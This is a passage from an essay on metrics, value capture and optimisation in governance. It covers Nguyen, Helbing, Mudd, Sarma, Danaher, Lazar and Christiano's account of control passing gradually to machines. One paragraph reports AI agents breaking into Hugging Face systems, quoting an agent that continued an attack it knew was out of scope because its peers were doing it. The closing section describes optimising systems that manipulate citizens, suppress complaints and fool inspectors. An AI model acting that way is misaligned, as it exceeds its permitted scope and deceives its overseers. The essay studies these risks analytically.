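The third condition excludes many cases. A woman who uses a step counter for three months, asks whether she feels any better, and throws it away if she doesn't has used a proxy under her own control. People who adapt a value from their parents or religion to their own lives have not been captured either. Someone who works for money to support a family is not captured unless money becomes all they care about. In the Tanner Humanities Center podcast *Scoring systems, games, and value capture*, Nguyen explains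 that a person working to support a family responds to an incentive and can still ask whether the job is worth it.

It can also happen without any change in what people say they value. A doctor at the clinic may sincerely say that she is there for her patients, but judge whether she has had a good day by the day's points. Nguyen calls this application capture. He suspects that it is as common as the wholesale kind, and it is harder to spot because asking the doctor about her values would not reveal it.

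He experienced value capture himself, through the rankings of philosophy journals and departments. He says in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* that he gave up the chance of a lucrative career for a subject he loved, then found himself writing "boring philosophy I hate" to move up a list. Sanders, in *The Magpie 4*, quotes him describing those rankings as two websites that have no official authority but that most professional philosophers follow closely.

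### The law school rankings

His main evidence comes from *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), in which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder study the law school rankings published by the magazine *US News & World Report*. As Nguyen reports their account, applicants used to learn about law schools by reading about them, talking to people and visiting. The schools had different missions. Some concentrated on academic research, some on corporate law, and others on serving local communities or groups with few lawyers of their own. To choose among them, applicants had to think about what sort of lawyer they wanted to be.

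Espeland and Sauder examined online discussions among applicants and found that rankings came to dominate most applicants' choice of school. Most seemed to care about a school's rank for its own sake, not only because employers cared about it.

The schools changed as well. The ranking gave the most weight to new students' college grades and admission-test scores and to graduates' employment rate. Suppose that a school with 100 places admits 80 students who average 160 on the test and 20 local applicants who average 150, for an overall average of 158. A rival that ignores local applicants and averages 159 will score higher on that measure, even if the first school teaches better. Donations and applications fell steeply at schools that dropped in the rankings, and Espeland and Sauder report that most of these schools abandoned their original missions.

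Nguyen thinks the administrators may have kept their values and yielded to pressure, but that the applicants adopted a magazine's definition of "best". The evidence for his claim about applicants is weaker, because researchers have to infer value capture from the way people talk, whereas anyone can look up a fall in donations. Applicants who discuss admissions online probably care more about rankings than those who don't. And an applicant who chases rank may simply want a job, since employers look at it.

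He has another case in which the incentives were smaller. The United Nations publishes a Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, the committee behind it issued a long report alongside the ranking, warning that a single number was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became intensely interested in their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. (Prestige is a reward of a kind, so even this case isn't quite pure.)

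### Why a crisp value wins

Nguyen gives several reasons why people tend to follow a clear number over a vague value they hold more deeply. The first two are about private reasoning. First, psychologists have found that people tend to believe what they find easy to take in, so a claim becomes more credible when it is repeated or printed in a more legible typeface. Numbers are familiar to everyone, and a ranking is easier to take in than a feeling that one would fit in at a particular school. Second, clear goals are enjoyable. In ordinary life, people struggle to say what they value, and find it even harder to tell whether they have achieved it, whereas someone who adopts a number as a goal knows what to do next and how well it is going.

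The advantage is larger in public, because people have to justify themselves to others who don't share their background. Nguyen asks readers to try explaining why a sour cabbage casserole is such a comfort on a bleak day, whereas a rise in citations needs no explanation. Listeners also tend to treat a clear explanation as a sign that the speaker understands the subject, but a metric is easy to explain only because its designers have removed the context. Nguyen has seen the result in meetings, where a department agrees that it cares most about fostering curiosity but bases its daily decisions on whatever clear metrics are available.

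This helps explain the second step of the argument about optimisation, in which whoever improves the number gains the claim to decide. Suppose one doctor at the clinic can show that her method raises the score by 8 points, and another thinks the method makes patients less willing to talk. Only the first doctor has a figure to present, which gives her an advantage whether or not she is right.

### Values made for large institutions

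People take their values from outside themselves all the time, and many people who buy a step counter want it to change them, so Nguyen has to explain what harm value capture does. He considers three candidates: that it weakens people's control over their own values, that no explicit formula can hold everything people care about, and that values made for large institutions don't fit the individuals who adopt them. He is undecided about the first and bases his case on the third. An earlier version of his argument relied on autonomy, but he says it was undermined by feminist philosophers' work on how far social ties shape even autonomous people.

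Nguyen borrows here from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who holds that people learn what to value by taking up a goal, living with it, and treating interest or boredom as evidence of whether it suits them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first tried to climb harder and harder grades, as most beginners do, and it made him miserable. He then began looking for elegant routes he could climb with control, and he flourished. Groups adjust their values in the same way. Improvising comedians, for example, have learned to accept every suggestion and build on it, though the same rule would ruin a philosophy seminar.

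An institutional metric doesn't allow this kind of adjustment. A large organisation has to compare and add up cases from different places, and it needs the same result from staff who have never met. Its metrics must therefore be narrow and rigid, even if it is a well-meaning charity. Rothfeld (2026), in *A Philosopher’s Case for Living Playfully Without Keeping Score*, singles out the grade as an example. A teacher who writes comments can give different advice to a future nurse and a future journalist. A grade puts both on one scale, which lets an admissions officer sort thousands of applicants in a spreadsheet and discard everyone below a cutoff. Nguyen cites historians of American schooling who say that the modern system developed to suit administrators and employers. Better metrics would therefore not solve the problem, because the narrowness and rigidity that make a metric useful to an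 institution also make it a bad personal value.

The argument is persuasive about climbing, where the climber soon knows whether he is enjoying himself, but less persuasive where experience is a poor guide. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so a patient who adjusts his goals by how he feels will do worse than one who worries about a ready-made target. The learning Millgram describes requires feedback, and people often adopt a metric because they have no feedback to learn from.

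Nguyen accepts that the benefits of standardised targets outweigh their drawbacks for some purposes, such as cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates. He proposes "value federalism", in which people pursue some values on the largest scale and others only within a town, a profession or their own lives, much as a federal state divides up its laws.

### *The Score* and its reviewers

Nguyen's book *The Score* (January 2026) points out that people love the scoring in games, even though it is as crude as any metric. A board game might award one point for a cow and two for a piece of gold. Crudeness alone therefore can't explain why performance reviews are deadening.

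His answer, given to the Tanner Humanities Center, is that players can stop, change the rules or switch to another game, whereas no student can opt out of a grade average. Players also separate the goal of a game from their purpose in playing it. When friends play cards for an evening, the goal is to win and the purpose is to have fun, so someone who loses every hand may still have a good evening.

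The book groups the pressures on institutions under four headings, which it calls the horsemen of bureaucracy. Reactor summarises what each one gives and takes:

| Horseman | What the institution gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Information that people anywhere can understand | Local detail |
| Rules | Consistency | Adaptability |
| Replaceable parts | Staff and units that it can swap | Deep experience of a particular kind |
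| Control | A stable and predictable world | Autonomy and customisation |

The book gives the example of charities, which donors often rate by their overhead ratio, comparing what a charity spends on itself with what it spends on its cause. Hiring an expert to work out whether a programme does any good raises a charity's overheads, so the charity gets a worse rating for buying the knowledge it needs to judge how to spend its money well.

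Several reviewers admire the book but object to parts of it. Ruthanna Emrys, who reviewed it for Reactor, used to develop measures of whether new technologies did what their sellers claimed. She thinks that without such checks, governments buy based on a sales pitch. She finds the book a bit dismissive of the power people get from standardisation. She says it treats the printing press mainly as a way of centralising official speech, although the press also helped heretics and revolutionaries spread their ideas.

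Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, writes about board games and objects to comparing metrics with game scoring. He argues that scoring is part of a game's design, and without it there would be no game. Metrics come afterwards, and a list of countries by national income is not a verdict until somebody treats it as one. He therefore thinks people can ignore many metrics once they see that they aren't scores. But he admits that his opinion of grades will not persuade a college to admit his son, who is in high school. For someone in that position, it makes little difference whether a metric is a scoring system or only treated as one. Martin also disputes Nguyen's claim that serious users of BoardGameGeek pay little attention to its overall ranking. Users have sent him plenty of messages about it, and publishers print it in their advertisements.

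The philosophy writer Jared Henderson wrote in his review, *Playing Somebody Else's Game*, that he wished he had written the book himself. He was more sceptical later, in *Value capture is monocropping for the soul*. The book describes games as sealed off from the rest of life, and he found this romantic. If he is right, games and institutions differ less sharply than the book suggests, since professional athletes and gamblers cannot simply walk away from a score. In *Score-Keeping and Convergence*, he reports that a few members of his reading group thought the book unfair to metrics in general.

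Henderson's most precise complaint, in *Metrics create hermeneutical injustice*, is that the claim in the title doesn't specify how many metrics it covers. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses "hermeneutical injustice" for the harm people suffer when they lack the concepts to make sense of their own experience, as women did before anyone had the concept of sexual harassment. Henderson points out that a sentence of this form can be true even if it applies to few cases. "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true, although many species don't. The claim about metrics might likewise mean that all, most or some metrics do this harm, and a government deciding whether to keep a particular metric would need to know which.

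### Whether the old judgement was any good

Critics of metrics often belong to the professions whose judgement they defend. In *On Metrics*, Orzel, who comes from a quantitative science, says he can't stand the pointless accumulation of numbers. But he declines to join Muller's campaign, largely because of Muller's faith in judgement acquired by experience, an idea Orzel notes is very flattering to professors.

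The critics' own books contain cases that complicate their defence of judgement. The measures used in old France reflected local knowledge, but Scott describes how landlords exploited them. A lord who controlled the size of the basket could raise a rent in grain without changing the number of baskets. Many of the petitions that French communities drew up in 1789 asked for uniform measures. Porter describes British actuaries telling a parliamentary committee in 1853 that no fixed rule could replace an experienced actuary's opinion of whether a life insurer was sound. But policyholders could not tell which actuaries to trust.

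In both cases the discretion suited the people who exercised it, and the demand for numbers came from outsiders. The same may be true of law schools. Visiting several schools and talking to lawyers is a good way to choose, but it is easier for applicants who have money for travel and lawyers in the family. For applicants with neither, a crude ranking may be the first information anyone has offered them. Scott's forest is different because the outsider was the state, and it ignored the knowledge of people who were among the poorest.

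The reliability of judgement also depends heavily on whether people find out when they are wrong. Villagers who misjudge a pasture see thin cattle the same year, but a federal judge who passes too long a sentence may never learn of it, and an underwriter may wait years to discover that a price was too low. The critics' most convincing examples come from work where mistakes soon show, while much of the evidence of noise in human decisions comes from work where they show late or never. Both sides can therefore be right about the people they studied, but it would be a mistake to apply either side's findings to the other kind of work.

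### Where the judgement goes

Somebody at the magazine chose the weights in the law school formula, so judgement has arguably moved rather than disappeared, passing from thousands of applicants and hundreds of admissions staff to the few people who design the measure. Porter's warning about what governments leave out supports this reading. So do Power's account of auditors and Muller's account of managers, both of whom gain influence as practitioners lose it.

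But only part of this judgement can move to the designer, who makes the rule before the case arrives and so cannot judge whether it fits. An editor who sets the weight for test scores never meets the applicant who would have thrived at a school with a local mission. Unless someone can still make exceptions, nobody decides whether the rule suits that applicant. People who use a metric also tend to overlook its designers' doubts. The committee that produced the Human Development Index considered its limits carefully and described them at length, but governments used the number and disregarded the report.

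Insiders sometimes design the metrics themselves. Nguyen describes a slightly fictionalised campaign at his university to protect the humanities from budget cuts. The staff set their own targets of 5% more posts and a 20% rise in the representation of people of colour. He also wanted to press for creative work and a wider range of intellectual interests, but the group needed targets that changing representatives could track for years, and nobody had a measure of creativity. The staff chose targets they approved of but lost the goals they could not measure, which Nguyen calls value swamping.

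The critics give good evidence that decisions have moved away from officials, but weaker evidence of how much good judgement was lost as a result. They work from cases that went wrong and seldom count how often officials used to make sensible or foolish exceptions. Without that count, it is hard to say how much good judgement an institution has lost by adopting a given metric.

### Calculation and choice

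Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the only one of these critics who wrote mainly about machines. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements back into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped such programs could treat patients. He responded with *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*.

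In the book, Weizenbaum distinguishes deciding from choosing. Deciding is calculation, which a programmer can in principle automate once someone has supplied the aim and the rules. Choosing requires judgement, which he thinks draws on the experience of living a human life. At the clinic, the manager chooses the weights, and computing the timetable from them with the simplex method counts as deciding.

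John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, asked what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought the question obscene. He held that computers ought not to do certain things whether or not they can, so a machine that matched a judge's verdicts would not have answered his objection. His practical advice was narrower. Since nobody knows how to make computers wise, he argued, nobody should give them tasks that demand wisdom. A defender of algorithms could agree and still ask which tasks those are, since settling a routine benefits claim may take only a careful reading of the file.

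Weizenbaum also saw that programmers add to a large system for years and then leave, until nobody understands the whole of it, yet people go on relying on it. Judgement does not move to the designer in such a case, because there is no designer left to ask. He recalled that during the secret bombing of Cambodia, the Pentagon's computers converted true reports of air strikes into false ones, which went to government leaders. The defenders' promise that anyone can inspect a formula holds for a page of weights but is much harder to keep for a program of this kind.

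Porter, Scott and Power wrote about surveys, tables and paperwork, and Muller treats computers mainly as a cheap way to collect data. The devices in *Value Capture* show people a score but don't act for them. Others have since applied these ideas to AI. A University of Utah page argues that programs trained on institutional data are likely to inherit its limits, and that an algorithm built around graduation rates will miss whether students have become more curious or reflective. Burk (2021), in *Algorithmic Legal Metrics*, notes that officials already use predictions to allocate health care and social services, and complains that people debating bias and transparency have neglected known sociological harms.

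Nguyen's remedy is to step back now and then and check the number against the purpose it was meant to serve. He managed this because the work bored him and he remembered why he had taken up philosophy. If the clinic's manager hands the bookings to a machine agent whose only instruction is to raise the score, the agent has no earlier purpose to check it against, so the manager has to do the checking. For that she needs to know how the patients are as well as how many points they earned.

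## The case that society is not an optimisation problem

Many of the critics discussed so far objected to particular metrics, or to people who took them too seriously, and better metrics might satisfy some of them. Other writers reject optimisation as a model for governing even where the metrics are good. Some argue that society doesn't meet the conditions under which optimisation works, some that optimisation can't determine which ends to pursue, and others that good results don't give anyone the right to rule. A reader can accept any one of these arguments without accepting the others.

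### Helbing's conditions

In Edge's *Society Is Not A Machine, Optimization Not The Right Paradigm!*, Dirk Helbing, a physicist who turned to the study of society, attacks what he calls a "magic formula": more data brings more knowledge, more knowledge brings more power, and more power brings more success. If the formula were true, a "wise king" with enough data could steer a country in the best possible way. Helbing thinks this would perhaps work under four conditions:

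- The ruler knows the right goal function (another name for the objective function).
- The world changes slowly enough.
- The world is predictable enough.
- The world is simple enough.

He thinks none of them holds. People disagree about whether the goal should be income per head or sustainability, long life or happiness. Innovation keeps changing the world, and the world's growing networks add complexity faster than anyone can collect or process data about it.

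Helbing's example is the phantom traffic jam, which forms without an accident or roadworks. Suppose one driver slows by 2 km/h, and each driver behind notices a moment late and slows by 10% more than the driver in front. The thirtieth car behind has to slow by about 35 km/h and the fortieth by about 90, which on many roads means stopping. Helbing says that nobody could prevent such jams even by reading every driver's mind. This is probably because none of the drivers intended to stop, and the jam comes from the way they react to each other.

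Helbing's remedy is distributed control. Driver-assistance systems would use real-time data to adjust how each car responds to the traffic around it, and no control centre would need to know where anyone was going. If each car slowed by 10% less than the one in front, the original slowdown of 2 km/h would shrink to less than 0.1 km/h by the thirtieth car. He wants societies to rely in the same way on adaptation, resilience and diversity.

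Formal models have related problems. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) describes a transport authority that first decides how many lanes to reserve for full cars and then sets the toll, although the toll changes the number of cars and so the value of the reserved lanes. The paper also discusses predictive policing. Two districts might have equal crime, but by chance the police record six offences in one and four in the other. If software then sends the patrols to the first district, officers will record more crime there, and the next month's data will seem to confirm its choice.

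However, Helbing's conditions are stricter than necessary. Engineers have methods for optimising under uncertainty, and they can solve a problem again when new data arrive, much as O'Reilly proposed for regulation. Dantzig developed his method for military logistics, which can change quickly and unpredictably. Helbing also gives no figures to support his claim that complexity grows faster than data.

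Helbing's conditions help explain where optimisation goes wrong. In The Ideas Letter, Tinline cites the technology analyst Dan Wang, whose book *Breakneck* (2025) argues that American elites could learn from how well China's engineers build. But Wang also complains that China's leaders treat everything from factories to childbirth as a flow they can adjust by turning valves. The one-child policy is an example. Helbing's conditions hold fairly well for a dam but not for the number of children people want.

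The condition about the goal is the hardest to get round, because more data or computing power cannot settle what the goal should be.

### Whether adaptation also has an objective

Helbing's alternative has the same problem. A driver-assistance system needs a target, such as the gap it should keep from the car in front. Larger gaps are safer, but beyond some point they let fewer cars through in an hour. Whoever sets the gap has to weigh safety against traffic flow, so part of the optimisation happens before anyone drives the car.

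Resilience also needs a definition. If the state rescues every failing bank, the banking system may recover quickly from a crash, but at the taxpayer's expense. Helbing even defends democracy partly by its results, citing a study by Heinrich Nax and Anke Schorr which found that weakening democracy brings short-run economic gains but slower long-run growth. This is useful evidence against the wise king, but it measures democracy's success by economic growth, and Helbing doubts that anyone knows whether output is the right goal.

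Markets also distribute control, and Tinline counts them as a form of optimisation. The economist Friedrich Hayek opposed central planning, but in Tinline's view Hayek relied on free markets to optimise the economy through the information in prices.

Distributed control can limit the harm from a mistake. Bad settings in one car make only that car brake badly, whereas a bad national objective affects everyone. People can also compare several local objectives and copy the one that works best. These are good reasons to prefer many small optimisers to a single large one, provided they differ, since cars that all run the same manufacturer's software share its faults.

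### Hume, Kant and the choice of ends

In October 2026 the philosopher Sasha Mudd published an essay in Aeon about the claim that intelligence is optimisation. Science and Culture's *The Exceptional Place of Human Reason* (2026) reprints her account of a lecture in which a computer scientist told the audience that large language models optimise and get better at it through experience, and that this is intelligence.

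Mudd traces this idea to David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". On this view, people use reason to find the means to whatever they already want. Immanuel Kant thought people could also use reason to judge the ends, by asking whether an end can be justified, whether someone could will it without contradiction, and whether pursuing it treats other people as persons or as tools.

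Mudd argues that Kant's question remains even if we define intelligence as optimisation. *Boards ask how a model performs* (Neely, 2026) summarises her essay as saying that the choice of ends passes unnoticed to whoever controls the objective function, and that profit, speed and engagement then become defaults nobody has debated. In her words, "what cannot be justified openly is smuggled in as architecture". Neely, who advises companies on technology, gives a business example. A team picks a metric because it is easy to measure, a supplier ships software with a default objective, and the trial succeeds by that measure. Eighteen months later, nobody can say who decided that the company wanted this.

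Downes (2026), in *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, a commentary with the same title as Mudd's essay, disagrees with her conclusion but praises her summary of Hume and Kant. He adds that Hume's passions include a moral sense, which she should have discussed. A follower of Hume can therefore condemn an end too. She can find it repugnant to keep teenagers awake for advertising revenue, and deny only that she reached that judgement by reasoning alone. The argument therefore doesn't depend on Kant being right, because neither philosopher thought that finding the best means to an end shows whether the end is good.

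That conclusion is compatible with a great deal of optimisation. O'Reilly and Hanson both leave the goals to elected representatives, and a minister who chooses an aim and asks a computer for the cheapest way to reach it has not given up her judgement. Mudd also worries that people who grow used to being "predicted, nudged, ranked and served" may lose confidence in asking which ends deserve their allegiance. This is a prediction about psychology, which Hume's and Kant's arguments cannot settle.

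### Values inside the model

People who try to choose the ends first and optimise afterwards find the two steps difficult to separate. Laufer and colleagues show that modellers make value judgements in all three parts of an optimisation problem: the decisions, the objectives and the constraints.

The modeller's choices enter most obviously through the objective function, as with the clinic's weights. They also enter, less obviously, through the decision variable. A modeller may treat a regulatory fine as a single sum that the regulator is free to choose. Real fines come out of negotiation and procedure, so the modeller has assumed that the regulator is in control, and nobody has asked whether it should be. Setting the constraints involves similar choices about which limits to treat as fixed.

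Leaving something out of a model is also a choice, though not always a conscious one. A shirt company that minimises the cost of its cloth may end up buying from a factory with dangerous working conditions. The modeller may not have known about the conditions, or may have known and kept quiet, and Laufer and colleagues point out that nobody can tell which by reading the model. They object to people treating the word "optimal" as a justification, but they don't think these problems make optimisation useless.

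Software that infers people's values from their behaviour can get them wrong, because behaviour is ambiguous. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, questions three assumptions: that values can be inferred from behaviour and put into numbers, that the numbers capture what matters, and that precise values make suitable targets for optimisation. Her example is the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's account of cockfights in Bali, where men would stake a large part of a year's income, at even odds, on a bird that was visibly outmatched. A program trained only on the bets might classify the men as reckless or bad at judging birds, but Geertz concluded that they were showing loyalty and saving face. More data on bets would not correct the program, because the missing information is how the men were related to each other. Anthropologists learn such things by living in a place for one to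 three years, which Schmer-Galunder admits is impractical for building AI.

### Solutionism and "social optimization"

In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), Evgeny Morozov argued that optimisation spreads anyway because of solutionism, the belief that everything that can be fixed should be fixed. He observed that when digital tools are cheap, the available fix can determine what people regard as a problem. A city offered parking sensors, for instance, may start to treat parking as an urgent problem.

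In *System Error* (2021), the Stanford academics Rob Reich, Mehran Sahami and Jeremy Weinstein criticised an "optimization mindset" that they argue has spread beyond the areas where it is effective. Programmers learn to remove friction and save time at work, and some come to approach the rest of life the same way.

Tinline uses "social optimization" to mean the belief that optimisation can transform society as a whole. He thinks it favours whatever can be measured and directs individuals towards improving themselves when they might be asking who holds power. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who answered critics of self-tracking by saying that meaningfulness is hard to measure and therefore hard to optimise. Tinline also cites the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who dismissed the idea of "corporate power" because it did not correspond to anything measurable. Kelly's remark is true,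 but it would be a mistake to conclude that what is hard to optimise is not worth bothering with.

Tinline compares this with social Darwinism. In the decades after the American Civil War, industrialists such as Andrew Carnegie admired the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who had applied evolution to society and written of the "survival of the fittest". This use of a theory about species gave rich men a reason to think they deserved their wealth. Tinline believes technology companies are now stretching a method from military logistics in much the same way.

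The comparison is fair as a warning about how powerful people use ideas, but Carnegie's enthusiasm for Spencer was not evidence against Darwin's theory. Tinline notes that Marxists and Christian reformers drew different lessons from evolution. He also accepts that optimisation could serve other aims, since a government could set strict limits on inequality and accept a loss of efficiency, or use optimisation to reduce waste during the climate emergency. By the end of his essay, he objects much less to optimisation itself than to who chooses the objective and the constraints. He also prefers a leader's judgement to an algorithm in less calculable areas of life, but he does not address the evidence that such judgement is often noisy.

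In an essay excerpted in Unsung's *The focus on optimization was a time-limited social fact*, the communication scholar Dave Karpf says optimisation was clearly no longer a priority for the big technology platforms by 2025. Google's search results had got worse and Amazon was full of fake reviews, but both companies still dominated their markets. However, Karpf may be describing a change in what the platforms optimise for. Worse search results are a failure if the goal is to help users, but they could be compatible with maximising advertising revenue.

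### Constraints and several objectives

Defenders of optimisation can correctly reply that the mathematics does not limit them to one value. They can include fairness or safety either as a constraint or as another term in the objective, but which they choose makes a large difference.

Suppose a developer is building 100 flats. An ordinary flat earns a profit of £50,000 and a rent-controlled one £10,000, and the city requires at least 20 rent-controlled flats. The developer builds exactly 20 and makes £4.2 million. Laufer and colleagues observe that the best solution usually only just satisfies the constraint. The rule guarantees a minimum but gives the developer no reason to build a twenty-first rent-controlled flat, however many families need one.

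Now suppose the city builds the flats itself and values each rent-controlled flat at its profit plus a fixed bonus. With a bonus of £39,000 it builds no rent-controlled flats, and with £41,000 it builds 100. Few people want either result. A bonus that falls with each flat works better. If it starts at £70,000 and drops by £1,000 for each further rent-controlled flat, the city builds 30, because the thirty-first would be worth no more than an ordinary flat.

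The city can also keep its goals separate. A computer can discard every plan that could house more low-income families without reducing profit, and councillors can then choose among the rest according to their values. One remaining plan has 20 rent-controlled flats and a profit of £4.2 million, and another has 30 flats and a profit of £3.8 million.

These techniques answer the objection that optimisation can serve only one goal. But somebody still has to choose the 20, the £70,000 or the plan, as Mudd argues. The choice of form also affects who benefits. In another example from Laufer and colleagues, a private bus company may maximise profit subject to a minimum level of service for poor districts, while a public agency may maximise access subject to a budget. Both take account of access and cost, but poor districts may get very different services.

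### Whether optimising systems can respond to norms

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, makes the much stronger claim that no optimising system can be governed by norms, however carefully people write its objective. A norm here is a standard, such as not asserting things without evidence, that applies even in situations nobody foresaw. Sarma argues that a system responds to norms only if it has limits that no benefit can outweigh, and can stop when it is about to cross one.

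The argument is aimed at language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a model to predict text. They then ask people to rank its answers, train a second model on those rankings to score answers, and adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. That single score has to cover truthfulness, politeness and safety. If accuracy contributes 100 points, Sarma says, the system will sacrifice it for 101 points of user satisfaction. On this account the system has no real limits, because it would give up any value for a large enough gain in another.

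That is broadly right as a description of this kind of training, but less accurate about the finished model. In ordinary use, a language model draws each word or part of a word from a probability distribution, usually with no reward model running to score the alternatives. Sarma acknowledges the random draw, and replies that a model that picks a lower-scoring word has stopped by chance and not because it ought to stop. This is true, but it doesn't show that every output maximises a score. A process that selects for one quantity can produce something that pursues others. For example, natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but it produced people who use contraception.

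Sarma also rejects ranking values in strict order, arguing that the designer must decide how much of the first value is enough before moving to the second, and that this decision reveals how much of the second value the first is worth. But a threshold does not set a rate of exchange between the two. If a hospital must meet a safety standard before it considers cost, no saving can make up for falling short.

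Another of Sarma's examples is an autopilot that keeps flying smoothly when its instruments contradict each other, whereas a human pilot would break off. Real autopilots can disconnect when their airspeed readings disagree, as one did on Air France flight 447 in 2009. The crew then lost control of the aircraft, so the ability to stop is not enough by itself. Sarma would call the automatic disconnect external management, like filters that block a model's output. That distinction may be decisive for a philosopher of agency, but it matters more to a benefits office that the whole arrangement stops when it should.

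The claim is also difficult to test. Sarma holds that outside observation can prove the absence of norm-responsiveness but never its presence, so no amount of good behaviour could count against the claim.

Bad behaviour by AI agents lends some support to Sarma's argument. In 2026 agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* quotes a log in which an agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It looks very much as though the agent put its goal ahead of a limit it had recognised. The article blames training on poor metrics and recommends narrower tasks with measures that are harder to game, whereas Sarma thinks no such repair can work. The log fits both explanations, and people sometimes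 justify misconduct in the same way.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Even if people agreed on the goals, the model was accurate and the software kept to its limits, one could still object that being able to govern well does not give the software the right to govern. A stranger who could manage a family's money better than the family does would still have no right to take over its bank account.

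The philosopher David Estlund made this point about rule by experts, which political theorists call epistocracy. He granted that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at finding them, but he denied that knowing better gives anyone the right to rule.

John Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, modelled an argument about machines on Estlund's. Algocracy is his term for governance organised and structured by computer algorithms. He set aside privacy and concentrated on whether people can follow the reasoning behind decisions that bind them. In outline, his argument runs:

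1. A procedure for making public decisions is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
2. Reliance on algorithms limits people's ability to take part in public decisions and understand them.
3. Reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Someone who judges governments only by results will reject the first premise. Few people apply that standard consistently, since most would object to a competent dictator. But few people insist on public participation in every decision, including routine ones such as the timing of traffic lights. The premise is most plausible for decisions that are coercive and disputed, such as prison sentences or the removal of children from their parents.

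The second premise is weak for a published table of points and stronger for a model with millions of learned parameters, where a claimant may be refused without a reason she could understand or dispute. Most citizens have never read a bureaucracy's rules either, but a lawyer can usually read them and make an official defend them.

Danaher's argument also survives a reply that works against Estlund's. If critics ask what makes a machine the boss, its defenders can reply that an elected parliament passed a law giving it the job. That may settle who authorised the system, but it doesn't help citizens understand its decisions. Citizens who can't understand those decisions will find it hard to judge whether parliament should renew the law.

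He considered two responses. The first, resistance, means refusing to use such systems or removing them, which gives up whatever they do well. If an algorithm for dispatching ambulances saves 50 more lives a year than human dispatchers, resistance means that 50 more people die each year, and it is difficult to tell their families that keeping human dispatchers was worth it.

Accommodation means keeping the systems and finding ways for people to continue taking part. People might improve their own mental abilities, work in partnership with algorithms, or use technology to watch those in power. Hughes's "cyborg citizens" are an example. But someone who uses one program to check another has to trust the first, so her understanding may not have improved. Danaher thought neither response was likely to succeed without risking other things that people value in public decision-making.

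### Lazar and authority in the Algorithmic City

Danaher wrote about public decisions, but private companies also govern people by algorithm. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar uses "Algorithmic City" for the network of social relations that run through algorithmic intermediaries, his term for systems such as social media, search engines, online markets and messaging apps. A risk score that a judge consults before granting bail falls outside his definition because it doesn't carry communication between people.

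Lazar defines power roughly as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs and desires, and he describes three ways intermediaries affect it. They give their designers power over users, as when a change in search results ruins a business. They give some users power over others, for example by making harassment easy. Over time, they change wider social structures, such as how people find work or partners. He says that when people say an algorithm has power, they generally mean that it gives power to those who design or deploy it, although he allows for exceptions.

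He does not want to abolish this power. He argues that people can exercise it properly if they meet three standards:

- They use it for ends that are justified.
- They follow legitimate procedures.
- They have the authority to use it.

A social network might meet the first two and fail the third. Suppose it removes threats of violence, applies the same rules to everyone and hears appeals promptly. Its users could still ask why a company's executives should set the rules for a country's political debate, and improving the algorithm would not give the executives that authority. Users' agreement to the company's terms may not give it either, because an intermediary can lock people out of a vital market or a meaningful relationship, and they may accept the terms to avoid losing access.

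Intermediaries also enforce rules differently from most laws, by making it impossible to break them. When users of Horizon, Meta's virtual world, groped other people's avatars, the company programmed a boundary around each avatar that prevented it. The same technique can also remove options that people sometimes have good reason to take. A driver rushing a child to hospital can break the speed limit and explain herself to a judge afterwards. If her car's software enforces the limit, she cannot break it, even if it is the best limit anyone could have calculated.

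## The argument that control passes to machine agents step by step

Several AI researchers argue that a country may gradually lose the ability to stop using algorithms it has come to dislike, without anyone deciding that it should and without any machine rebelling. Presumably, parliament could otherwise repeal the law that authorised the algorithms, and customers could close their accounts. The researchers' work supplies the middle steps of the argument that optimisation leads to machine control.

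### Christiano's easy and hard goals

The best-known early version is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, then at OpenAI, thought people were probably wrong to picture an AI catastrophe as a malicious system taking everyone by surprise. He described two other ways to fail, the first of which depends on measurement.

Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. She can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search it for the message most likely to succeed. Both methods suit any goal whose results she can check quickly. Neither would help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can run that experiment many times and count the successes. Christiano lists five pairs of goals that differ in this way:

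| Easier to measure | Harder to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them work out what is true |
| Reducing their feeling of uncertainty | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Raising their reported life satisfaction | Helping them live a good life |
| Reducing reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing their wealth on paper | Increasing their effective control over resources |

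Institutions already find measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search far more strategies than people can, but only when developers can score the results. People will therefore choose measurable proxies for what they want, such as profit as a proxy for value to customers, and set machines to optimise them. For a while, people will notice when a proxy goes wrong, and will improve it or forbid the worst abuses. As the system grows more complicated, repairing it will become too hard for people to do unaided. They will then hand the repairs to machines too, and those machines will also optimise for something measurable.

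A police force that wants less crime might use software to reduce the number of reported crimes. At first the software sends patrols where they prevent crime, so both crime and the number of reports fall. Once better patrols achieve little more, the easiest way to lower the number may be to discourage people from reporting crimes. Christiano expects such a system eventually to hide the force's failures, suppress complaints and manipulate citizens. An automated inspector might catch this, but not if its own target is public confidence in the police, which the same tactics would raise.

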